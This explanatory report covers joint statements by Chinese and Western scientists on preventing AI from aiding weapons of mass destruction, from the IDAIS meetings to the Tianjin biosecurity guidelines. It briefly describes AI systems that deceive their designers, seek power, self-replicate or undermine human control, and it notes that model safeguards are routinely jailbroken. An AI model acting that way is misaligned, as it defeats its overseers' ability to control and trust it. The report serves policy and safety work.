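# Joint Chinese and Western Scientist Statements on AI and Weapons of Mass Destruction

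## How scientists' dialogues work, and the terms they use

Since 2021, scientists and former officials from China and Western countries have signed several joint texts on preventing the use of biology, and later artificial intelligence (AI), to make weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons). The best known came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has brought Chinese and Western AI scientists together five times since October 2023. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) ruled out any AI system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design such weapons, or that would breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The signatories called this a red line, meaning a capability or behaviour that no AI system should have or show, and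 drew four more for other dangers.

The text was unusual partly because of who signed it. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, counted 24 signatories. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. Two men who worked for the Chinese AI developers Zhipu AI and ByteDance also signed, although neither had voiced much concern about such risks before.

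The timing was also unusual, because the scientists agreed on a specific prohibition two months before the US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI. Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 (DefenseScoop, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). When the scientists met in Beijing, the two governments had agreed on AI only in general terms. Siddiqui et al. (2025) list the Bletchley Declaration, which both governments signed at a British summit in 2023, and a United Nations resolution on trustworthy AI, which the United States led and China co-sponsored. The General Assembly adopted that resolution ten days after the Beijing meeting. Neither document bans a weapons-related capability in AI systems.

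### Who sits at the table

Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined the terms "track one" and "track two" in 1981. Track I is ordinary diplomacy, in which ministers and diplomats speak for their governments. In a Track II dialogue, experts and former officials speak only for themselves. A Track 1.5 dialogue adds serving officials, who take part unofficially. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), points out that neither unofficial kind carries the weight of a meeting between governments.

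China and the United States have used all three tracks for AI or nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks were Track I, and so are the government talks on AI that came out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks those AI talks among the summit's main results. As an example of Track 1.5, *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from the Washington non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a nuclear dialogue that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included both active military officers and think-tank experts. A newer Track 1.5 series held its third session in Beijing in August 2026, with AI and trade on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Track II dialogues include the meeting in Thailand that coincided with the Geneva talks, and a long-running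 dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the American side says the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has survived because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

In practice, the distinction between Track II and Track 1.5 is not always clear. IDAIS is usually considered Track II, but AI Safety in China counts British government officials among the Beijing signatories, which on a strict reading would make the meeting Track 1.5. On the second day, the scientists also took their text to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the hosts' own account, says the officials responded enthusiastically, though the hosts had an incentive to report a warm reception.

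For *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a study by Founders Pledge, Christian Ruhl interviewed organisers and participants. Founders Pledge is a charity that advises donors and has funded several of these dialogues. Ruhl found an unspoken agreement that each side will brief its own government, even when no officials attended. He concludes that a Track II dialogue may effectively have to work as a Track 1.5 dialogue to affect policy at all.

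### Money, privacy and signatures

Much of the Western funding comes from philanthropy. Founders Pledge lists grants it made or advised on, including $100,000 for a Brookings dialogue on AI, $200,000 for talks on strategic nuclear risks, and €115,000 for a session on AI and biology that the American group INHR ran with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). It also recommends donations to FAR.AI, which has served as the umbrella organisation for IDAIS. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Chinese partners host meetings, and some, such as the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have state backing.

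Donors often cannot fund policy organisations inside China directly, so part of the appeal of a dialogue is that it puts them in touch with people who advise the government there. Ruhl also defends spending on good hotels and business-class flights. He argues that they make influential people more likely to come, and his interviewees said the real progress happened in side conversations or at the bar. He is explaining his own employer's grants, and he says his study is not a definitive case that the dialogues work.

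The talks are off the record because people who expect to see their words in print tend to repeat their government's position. Ruhl reports that Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely outside them. Many organisers apply the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. *Track 1.5 and Track 2 Diplomacy*, from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), describes meetings on Asian security that run this way. The USIP contributors note that the arrangement also lets serving officials float an idea, hear the objections, and drop it without embarrassing anyone.

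This privacy shields the talks from the public and the press far more than from governments. A participant in the AI and biology talks told DefenseScoop that he assumed someone on the Chinese side had the job of collecting information on the Americans. He did not mind, since a report through intelligence channels would carry the message faster. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a shorter summary of the same research, lists disinformation and interference with official diplomacy among the drawbacks.

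When participants publish something, it is often the only part of the exchange that outsiders can examine. In a typical case from another field, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) made public a list of recommendations after four days of off-the-record talks on the digital economy. Participants can also have influence by carrying ideas back to officials, which outsiders cannot see. Practitioners call this step transfer. Uptake occurs when a government then transmits, cites or carries out something that a joint statement proposed.

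During the Cold War, for example, scientists from both blocs met at the Pugwash Conferences and discussed a dispute over how to tell a secret nuclear test from an earthquake. Soviet participants had reacted badly to an American proposal for on-site inspectors, so the scientists suggested sealed seismic detectors instead. The governments never used the detectors, but President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, credited the idea with a breakthrough in talks that later produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Ruhl finds the evidence in this case strong but warns that self-promotion makes many such claims hard to judge.

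Signing one of these texts creates no legal duty. In most of them people sign as individuals, and NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, an international text with four signatories from Chinese organisations, notes that affiliations are listed for identification only. AI Safety in China likewise concluded that the signatures of Zhipu and ByteDance employees committed neither company to any safety measure. Organisations sometimes make the appeal in their own name, as in NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). It followed from a Track II meeting in Beijing in November 2025, and NTI states that the dialogue's two co-chairs signed it. It still binds no government, and American participants have a legal reason to keep that clear, because the Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorised negotiation with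 foreign governments a crime.

Signatories risk their reputations. Fu Ying's name on the Beijing text may well mean that the Chinese government did not object, but her signature alone does not establish that.

### The two conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and both China and the United States belong to it. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Legality therefore depends on purpose, so a culture that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory may be unlawful in a weapons plant. The convention has no inspection body, and negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Suspicion had undermined the convention long before then. The Soviet Union signed it and went on to run the largest biological weapons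 programme in history. Founders Pledge cites Ken Alibek, a senior figure in that programme who later moved to the United States, as saying that his colleagues took American defensive research at Fort Detrick as proof of a hidden offensive programme. This is one insider's recollection, but it illustrates why experts see value in meeting their counterparts when there are no inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much stronger system for checking compliance. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague, receives declarations from member states, inspects industrial sites, and has verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared. The last of these, held by the United States, was destroyed in 2023. The convention lists chemicals for inspection, but it bans any toxic chemical made or held for a prohibited purpose.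 The ban would therefore cover a new poison designed by an AI system, even if it was not listed.

Both treaties bind states and require them to prohibit the same conduct by people under their jurisdiction. So, strictly speaking, neither a lone terrorist nor an AI system can violate them. The sensible reading of the Beijing sentence is that no AI system should help anyone do what the treaties prohibit.

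### What AI could change

Signatories of NTI's statement distinguished two ways in which AI could matter to biological weapons. It could lower the barriers by giving someone with little training the knowledge and troubleshooting help to design, build and release a dangerous agent. The worry here is that a general chatbot could help a person who would otherwise have failed. AI could also raise the ceiling on harm by letting skilled people design pathogens that spread more easily or cause worse disease than anything in nature. That concern applies more to specialised tools trained on protein or genome data. The signatories called the timeline uncertain, but thought this second kind of misuse could become feasible within a few years without sufficient safeguards. They added that AI could also weaken defences, for instance by helping an attacker evade disease surveillance.

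The usual measure of the danger is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available means, such as the internet. A correct answer about a pathogen gives almost no uplift if the same answer is in a library. To measure uplift, researchers can give two similar groups the same task, let only one use the AI system, and compare the results. "Substantially increase", in the Beijing sentence, refers to uplift, though the signatories set no threshold. They also wrote "design", which is only one step, because a person with a perfect design may still be unable to grow, store or spread a biological agent.

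Most biology is dual use, meaning that the same work can serve peaceful and hostile ends. This makes measurement harder, because harmful knowledge is not a separate category. A model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape antibodies could help an attacker for the same reason it helps vaccine makers. People who work on this problem call their field biosecurity, which covers measures against the deliberate misuse of biology, while biosafety concerns accidents.

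Nucleic acid synthesis screening is one of the few checks that apply at a physical step. Companies make DNA and RNA to order and ship them to laboratories. In screening, the company compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. This catches a buyer whatever advice they got from AI, as long as every company they can order from screens and nobody has disguised the sequence. NTI and CACDA ask governments to make screening mandatory. Their proposal addresses non-state actors, meaning groups or individuals who act without a government's authority, and not state weapons programmes.

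A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot undo the release. Pacific Forum, a policy institute in Honolulu, says in a brief on China and the United States that these models' contribution to biological weapons risk is largely neglected, and argues that both countries have an interest in managing it together.

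### The joint texts by date

The main texts fall into two groups. One comes from life scientists and arms control experts and starts with a code of conduct that Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University helped to write. AI scientists produced the other through IDAIS, a series that Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua founded. The fifth IDAIS text, from London, appears in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). NTI's international statement is undated, but it probably dates from June 2025 or later, because it lists Bengio's affiliation as LawZero, a non-profit that he launched that month.

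| Date | Joint text | Organisers | Type of signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines | Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, InterAcademy Partnership | Institutions, as authors and endorsers |
| October 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford statement | The four founders, with the Safe AI Forum | Individual scientists and governance experts |
| March 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing statement | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Individual scientists, governance experts, company staff and a former vice minister |
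| September 2024 | IDAIS-Venice statement | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Individual scientists, governance experts and a former head of state |
| July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai statement | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Individual scientists and governance experts |
| Undated, probably mid-2025 or later | Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences | NTI, AIxBio Global Forum | Individuals from many countries |
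| February 2026 | NTI–CACDA joint statement | NTI, CACDA | Two co-chairs, for their organisations |
| April 2026 | IDAIS-London statement | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Individual scientists and governance experts |

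## The AI scientists' statements, from Oxford in 2023 to London in 2026

### A forecast at Ditchley Park

The first IDAIS meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Some reports wrongly put it at Bletchley Park. Gardels does so in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, even though he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the third meeting. The scientists released their statement on 31 October so that it would come out before the British government's AI safety summit, held at Bletchley at the start of November.

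FAR.AI organised the meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. One of the meeting's aims was to inform talks between governments, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped organise the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum was a FAR.AI project until it became independent in the second half of 2024.

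The 19 signatories listed in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) were mostly Western academics. Four worked for Chinese institutions: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Few signatories had government links. Sana Khareghani had once run the British government's Office for AI, and Karine Perset worked on AI policy at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

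One sentence of the statement was about weapons. The signatories wrote that the most advanced AI systems "may soon be capable enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction", and that users could easily get around the safety filters of the time. They offered no evidence for this forecast and did not say which weapons they meant.

They also asked governments to define red lines, without proposing any. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, together with every copy. That demand is hard to meet for open-weight models, because nobody can recall released copies. The signatories tried to deal with such models by asking for compulsory registration of all models above a capability threshold, "including open-source copies and derivatives".

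Developers would have to show, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. The English text requires them to do this "to regulators' satisfaction", while the Chinese text requires them to prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which is closer to a licence. In his own comment, Russell was blunter about developers who could not demonstrate safety: "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

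### Five red lines in Beijing

The scientists supplied the missing lines at their second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, at the Aman Summer Palace hotel in Beijing. The phrase "red lines" appears in the English title of their text. The Chinese title, as AI Safety in China points out, translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus". The five lines in the IDAIS text are these:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: people must explicitly approve, and help with, any copying or upgrading that a system does of itself. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
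- Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
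- Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross one of the other four lines.

The weapons line mostly concerns what people could do with an AI system's help, while the other four concern what a system might do on its own. A model could stay fully under human control and still cross the weapons line by giving useful answers to someone seeking such a weapon. The deception line adds some protection, since a model that hid its knowledge of pathogens from testers would breach that line too. The cyber line does not cover human attackers who use AI as a tool, the group that most worried the scientists in London two years later.

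The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to add to it at later meetings. They also set out how governments could enforce it.

Enforcement would begin within each country, which would register AI models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. Governments would then know about the most advanced AI within their borders and could stop dangerous models from spreading. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements.

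Countries would be under pressure to comply because their access to global markets would depend on an international audit of whether their rules met the global standard. The signatories wanted new multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, but they did not name an auditor or say who could exclude a country that failed the audit. This is the most ambitious part of the plan and the part scientists can do least to bring about themselves, since only governments can close a market.

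The burden of proof would fall on developers, as in the Oxford text. They would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Mathematical proof is plausible for some properties of software, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a chatbot cannot help a biologist make a weapon. In practice that leaves testing. The signatories admitted that the methods still had to be developed, and they wanted this done before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing a line.

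Finally, they called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, the same share as in the Oxford text. Some signatories individually asked for less. AI Safety in China reported that Zhang Hongjiang publicly supported a minimum of 10 or 15 per cent within weeks of signing, and that Zhang Ya-Qin's public call was also for less than a third.

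### The Beijing signatories and the officials they met

The mix of signatories had changed since Oxford. Of the 24 signatories, 13 were based in China, according to the affiliations listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a copy of the series' website on another host. Three came from the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the meeting. The Chinese business signatories included Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance, the investor Edward Tian, and Tian Tian, who runs the AI company RealAI. No employee of a Western AI developer signed.

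The same list includes no British government officials, although the newsletter AI Safety in China counted some among the signatories. Both give a total of 24, so either the newsletter made a mistake or the organisers later removed some names and added others. If the list is right, the signatures give no reason to class the meeting as Track 1.5.

Among the Chinese signatories, Fu Ying, the former vice minister, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, had strong government ties. Xue is an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie also places Fu, Xue and Yao among the leading figures of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of Chinese institutions that advises the government on AI and represents the country abroad.

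Carnegie thought the association's claim of government support was credible but called the exact relationship unclear. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that in July 2025 an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said publicly that the founding institutions had government support. The association shows that several people who signed the red lines had the standing to raise them with officials. It doesn't show that anyone in government approved the red lines, because it dates from February 2025, almost a year after the Beijing meeting.

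Xue made a similar case in an interview with *China Newsweek*, a magazine run by a state news service, published on 19 March 2024, a week after the meeting. He said countries should agree on "bottom lines" for AI safety, which he compared to the global rules on civil aviation. He also called for a ban on military uses of AI and for measures to stop extremist organisations from misusing it. AI Safety in China judged that these and other remarks he made that month were probably his strongest public statements on the subject up to then.

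Hinton's role is less clear. The organisers list him as a participant, but Concordia AI believes he first visited China in July 2025. If so, he joined or signed remotely.

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to officials and company heads. The talks also covered existential risk, the possibility that AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.ai, but none of the officials. Without knowing which ministries the officials came from, outsiders cannot judge how significant their reported enthusiasm was. A foreign ministry official would use a list of red lines very differently from a regulator with power over Chinese AI companies.

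Coverage outside China emphasized the scientists' comparison with Cold War efforts to prevent nuclear war, as in *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, a report in the trade publication Silicon UK.

### Venice and Shanghai: the weapons line recedes

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was meant to put the Beijing red lines into effect. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the hosts' announcement, describes the meeting as focused on enforcement and dates it to 6 to 8 September, while the series' page lists the start as 5 September. The Berggruen Institute co-hosted the meeting at its Casa dei Tre Oci.

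The resulting text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), does not contain the word "weapon". The signatories wrote of "malicious use" in general and included the earlier red line on weapons only by reference, asking developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement".

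The Venice text added a proposal for early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might cross a red line or come close to it. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it. For weapons, this would raise the alarm well before a model could give substantial help, which is more practical than waiting for proof that it had done so.

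The signatories also wanted an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. It would ensure that states adopted model registration, disclosure and tripwires, and states could again make market access depend on compliance. Third, the signatories proposed research into ways for one country to verify another's claims about the safety of its AI, with possible methods ranging from independent audits to mechanisms built into AI chips.

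The official text calls for safety funding to grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. Gardels prints a version with a target of one third, perhaps from an earlier draft, so the scientists may have dropped that target late in the negotiations.

More people signed the Venice statement than the Beijing one. They included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the first employee of a Western AI developer to sign one of these statements. Ong Chen Hui, then an assistant chief executive at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, also signed. Because the signatories included a serving official, Venice fits the description of a Track 1.5 meeting better than Beijing does. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), published by Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang Ya-Qin founded, reports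 that Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi took part remotely.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt mainly with deception by AI systems and the risk that they could escape human control. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted it. The scientists had previously described most of the danger as lying in the future, but they now wrote that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

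They called for safety assurance from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and red lines that other countries could verify. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* describes the red lines as actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI calls them behavioural red lines. That term fits the line on deception, since deceiving is something a system does, but it fits the Beijing line on weapons less well, because there the harm comes from what a person can do afterwards.

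The 32 Shanghai signatories included two from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that evaluates AI systems and helps write Chinese standards. Weapons remained part of Chinese discussion. Within days of the meeting, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, told the World AI Conference, also in Shanghai, that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

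As in Beijing, the scientists took their text to senior officials and company executives. Hinton also met Chen Jining, the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai and a member of its Politburo, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks it likely that Hinton raised the loss of human control over AI. The official summaries of the two meetings do not specify the safety risks discussed.

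### London and the return to biology

Weapons were a topic again at the fifth meeting, which the Safe AI Forum ran with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University lists the four founders among the signatories. The full text, in both languages, appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

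The statement is about misuse by non-state actors, with cyberattacks first. The signatories predicted that within a year people "with minimal capacity" would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They expected the same to happen more slowly in biology. They wrote that non-state actors *will* gain the cyber capabilities, but that AI *may* give new actors dangerous biological ones, possibly including the ability to design pathogens worse than any in nature.

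Their claims about existing models are more specific than those in any earlier text on weapons. In two years, they wrote, the most advanced systems went from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Controlled studies had found "substantial virology uplift in protocol generation" compared with internet access alone. They claimed less about hands-on work, saying that as of mid-2025 the systems could help non-experts with "some steps of laboratory work".

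The signatories also pointed to genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences as chatbots learn from text, and which had already generated "novel viable organisms". They thought AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, made the problem worse. Such agents can coordinate laboratory work, gather information and help build new specialised biological models.

The list is strong, but the signatories named none of the studies, so readers cannot check how large the gains were or how closely the tasks resembled making a weapon. The list also only partly supports the warning near the start of the text that AI is "putting lower-level biological capabilities within reach of non-experts". Writing a good protocol is one part of such a capability, and the only evidence the text gives about the physical work that follows is AI's help with some laboratory steps.

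The claim of "substantial" uplift is also close to the Beijing line, under which no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Although helping with virology protocols differs from helping to design a weapon, a reader might expect the London signatories to ask whether any model had reached the line. They did not, and their statement never uses the phrase "red line".

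The London statement instead proposed that only "validated users" should have access to dangerous biological capabilities and the data behind them until wider defences mature. Its example was a researcher whose institution had passed checks. While the Beijing signatories had wanted no system to have such capabilities, the London statement accepts that some will and seeks to control who can use them.

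#### Safeguards and data filtering

The signatories described current safeguards inside models, especially open-weight ones, as fragile and "routinely bypassed", and they wanted developers to combine several kinds of safeguard. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others operate outside it, such as programmes that give trusted users wider access, and separate programs (classifiers) that scan conversations for signs of misuse. The signatories also wanted governments to fund research to strengthen these measures and to help companies share what works.

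For proprietary models, which users can reach only through the developer, the signatories asked for stronger refusal training, identity checks and targeted monitoring. They also asked developers to make these models harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safety rules. They singled out the need for classifiers that better distinguish legitimate from malicious use, which is difficult because most biology is dual use.

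None of these measures works well once anyone can download a model, so for open-weight models the signatories turned to pre-training data filtering. The developer removes documents containing dangerous biological knowledge before training, so the model never learns it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, and a user who strips out the refusals can get at it. If the data was filtered, the user would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. The signatories therefore also asked governments to secure the most worrying pathogen datasets.

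They called the method "one of the few potential mitigations" for open-weight models but said it would not last as a solution on its own. They hoped it might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities while researchers worked on something stronger. Developers still had to find out how well it works at the scale of a commercial model and publish their filtering tools for others to use.

Filtering is also hard to reconcile with the rule about validated users, because developers cannot verify who uses a model once it has been downloaded. Taken literally, the rule would mean that developers should not release open-weight models with dangerous biological capabilities, but the signatories did not say so. They were firmer on cyberattacks. They wanted governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact instead of voluntary promises, on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay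 a release. They said this was especially important for open-weight models. The biological priorities contain no provision for delay.

#### Evaluation, synthesis screening and defences

The closest equivalent is a proposal for tiered evaluation, in which leading AI countries would build their own capacity to test whether a system gives experts and non-experts meaningful help with biological misuse. Testing for both groups matters because a model might help a novice past a first obstacle without teaching an expert anything, while a specialised tool that is useless to a novice might help an expert design something new.

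The signatories based their model for oversight on biosafety levels, which set stricter rules for laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. The authorities would get early access to systems that might give dangerous biological help, so that developers would not make the important judgements alone. The signatories did not specify how many tiers there should be, what would place a model in each, or what a developer would have to do at the top tier.

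They were most direct about nucleic acid synthesis screening. They asked governments, together with experts in countries that can make DNA and RNA, to coordinate on screening that is "comprehensive and mandatory", and called this an immediate priority. It would build on existing national rules. International coordination matters because buyers can order from abroad. Unlike most of the other priorities, screening does not depend on being able to measure what an AI model can do.

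The last priority was to invest in ways to detect, contain and respond to biological attacks. The signatories said that defences such as protective equipment, air filtration, antiviral drugs and disease surveillance already exist but remain immature and unevenly spread. They wanted particular attention to regions with weak biosecurity, since an outbreak there threatens everyone. They added that defensive research should not advance offensive capabilities as a by-product.

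They also made an economic argument to people who want AI to succeed, warning that an AI-enabled catastrophe would destroy public trust in the technology. They compared this to Chernobyl, which still undermines trust in nuclear power although modern reactors are far safer. Unlike the Oxford and Beijing statements, the London statement sets no target for safety spending.

### Where the English and Chinese London texts differ

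Tsinghua AIR labels the English text the original and the Chinese text its official translation. The two match closely except in three passages.

| Passage | English original | Chinese version, translated |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |
| Non-state actors | Individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI | Those acting without a government's authorisation, in organised groups or alone, from motives that include ideology and money |
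| What states should commit to | "prevention efforts" | Joint efforts to prevent these threats |

The Chinese text gives a sum of money ten times smaller than the English and a death toll ten times larger. These look like translation errors. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, which makes it easy to lose or gain a zero, and one wrong character in each phrase would produce both errors. Because the errors run in opposite directions, neither government's interests explain them.

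The Chinese definition depends on authorisation, so it would exclude a private hacking group that works on a government's orders. The English definition could include the same group, because the group is non-governmental whoever gives the orders. This difference matters especially for cyberattacks, where governments often accuse each other of using private groups as cover. The Chinese definition also omits the requirement of capacity. That requirement is odd in the English text, because the signatories were warning about people with very little capacity.

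The difference over commitment affects the main recommendation, which appears twice in each language. A government could satisfy the English sentence by tightening its own rules without talking to anyone, but the Chinese sentence requires it to work with others. Tsinghua University's English news report describes states as committing to "coordinated prevention efforts", which is closer to the Chinese.

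The English and Chinese versions are closer later in the text, where the signatories of both give leading AI countries, "the US and China in particular", a special responsibility for coordination. But a minister or journalist who quotes only the headline recommendation will be quoting a weaker request in English than in Chinese.

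## Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins and the code of conduct for life scientists

Life scientists from China and the United States together finished the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists more than two years before the AI scientists first met near Oxford. The guidelines set out ten short principles for preventing the misuse of biology, and universities, companies and governments can copy them into their own rules. Three bodies wrote them: the Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy at Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide association of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering.

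### How the two centres came together

The exchange between the two university centres has no agreed starting date. Zha Daojiong, a professor at Peking University, traced it to 2012 in the South China Morning Post opinion article *Amid tensions over Covid-19 origins, China and the world need to cooperate*, but he did not say what happened that year. He may have meant a meeting mentioned in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Center for Biosecurity Meets with Chinese Leaders in Public Health and Science* (2012). The American centre started at Johns Hopkins in 1998, but in 2012 it was called the Center for Biosecurity and belonged to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. It returned to Johns Hopkins in 2017. Its staff wrote in the 2012 notice that they had been "eager to be able to connect with Chinese experts", but the notice does not mention Tianjin, so 2012 may mark the centre's early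 contacts with China in general.

Firmer evidence comes from later in the decade. Liao's *The 2nd TJU-JHU Biosafety Workshop Held at TJU* describes a visit by three Johns Hopkins researchers to Tianjin on 28 June, probably in 2018. Much of the day was devoted to laboratory science. Zhang Weiwen, who directs the Tianjin centre, spoke about engineering cyanobacteria, and a colleague presented the university's work on building yeast chromosomes. The hosts thus practised synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, as well as studying its risks.

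The visitors and hosts also discussed joint research and exchanges of scholars and students. They formalised these plans in an agreement in May 2019 (Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy, *CBRS of Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, 2019). That July, young Chinese scholars attended a Johns Hopkins training programme in Washington. Some of them came from the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the center in Tianjin.

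The Chinese government had a larger part in this than the American accounts suggest. Xue Yang, a law professor who works at the Tianjin centre (not the Xue Lan who signed the Beijing red lines), describes the exchange as deliberate policy in *全球生物安全治理中的科学家行为准则探究* (2024). In this account, China had noticed how much Western think tanks shaped biosecurity policy and decided to build up one of its own. It helped the Tianjin centre register as a non-governmental organisation under the Biological Weapons Convention, then guided it to open a Track II dialogue with Johns Hopkins, which the government chose for its influence on American decisions.

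Xue's article argues throughout for China's role in the world, so it may exaggerate how far officials planned the exchange. But it is an unusually frank insider account, and it fits with Founders Pledge's finding that Track II dialogues involve an unspoken agreement that each side will brief its own government.

### The Washington meeting of July 2019

The agreement first led to a one-day meeting at the St. Regis Hotel in Washington on 26 July 2019, attended by more than 100 people. The Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder, paid for the work, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (2019). The report's project team included staff from both centres. Five of the 16 listed speakers came from Chinese institutions. Serving officials from the US State Department, the US health department, the Pentagon's research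 agency and the Chinese foreign ministry also spoke, so the meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

The report mainly emphasises points of agreement. It says China and the United States share a responsibility to set standards for the field because they lead it. It also says international rules are poorly suited to the new biology, and that governments will need a mix of binding law, voluntary guidelines and self-regulation. As an example of work already under way, the organisers cited a model code of conduct that China and Pakistan had proposed, but they said much more was needed.

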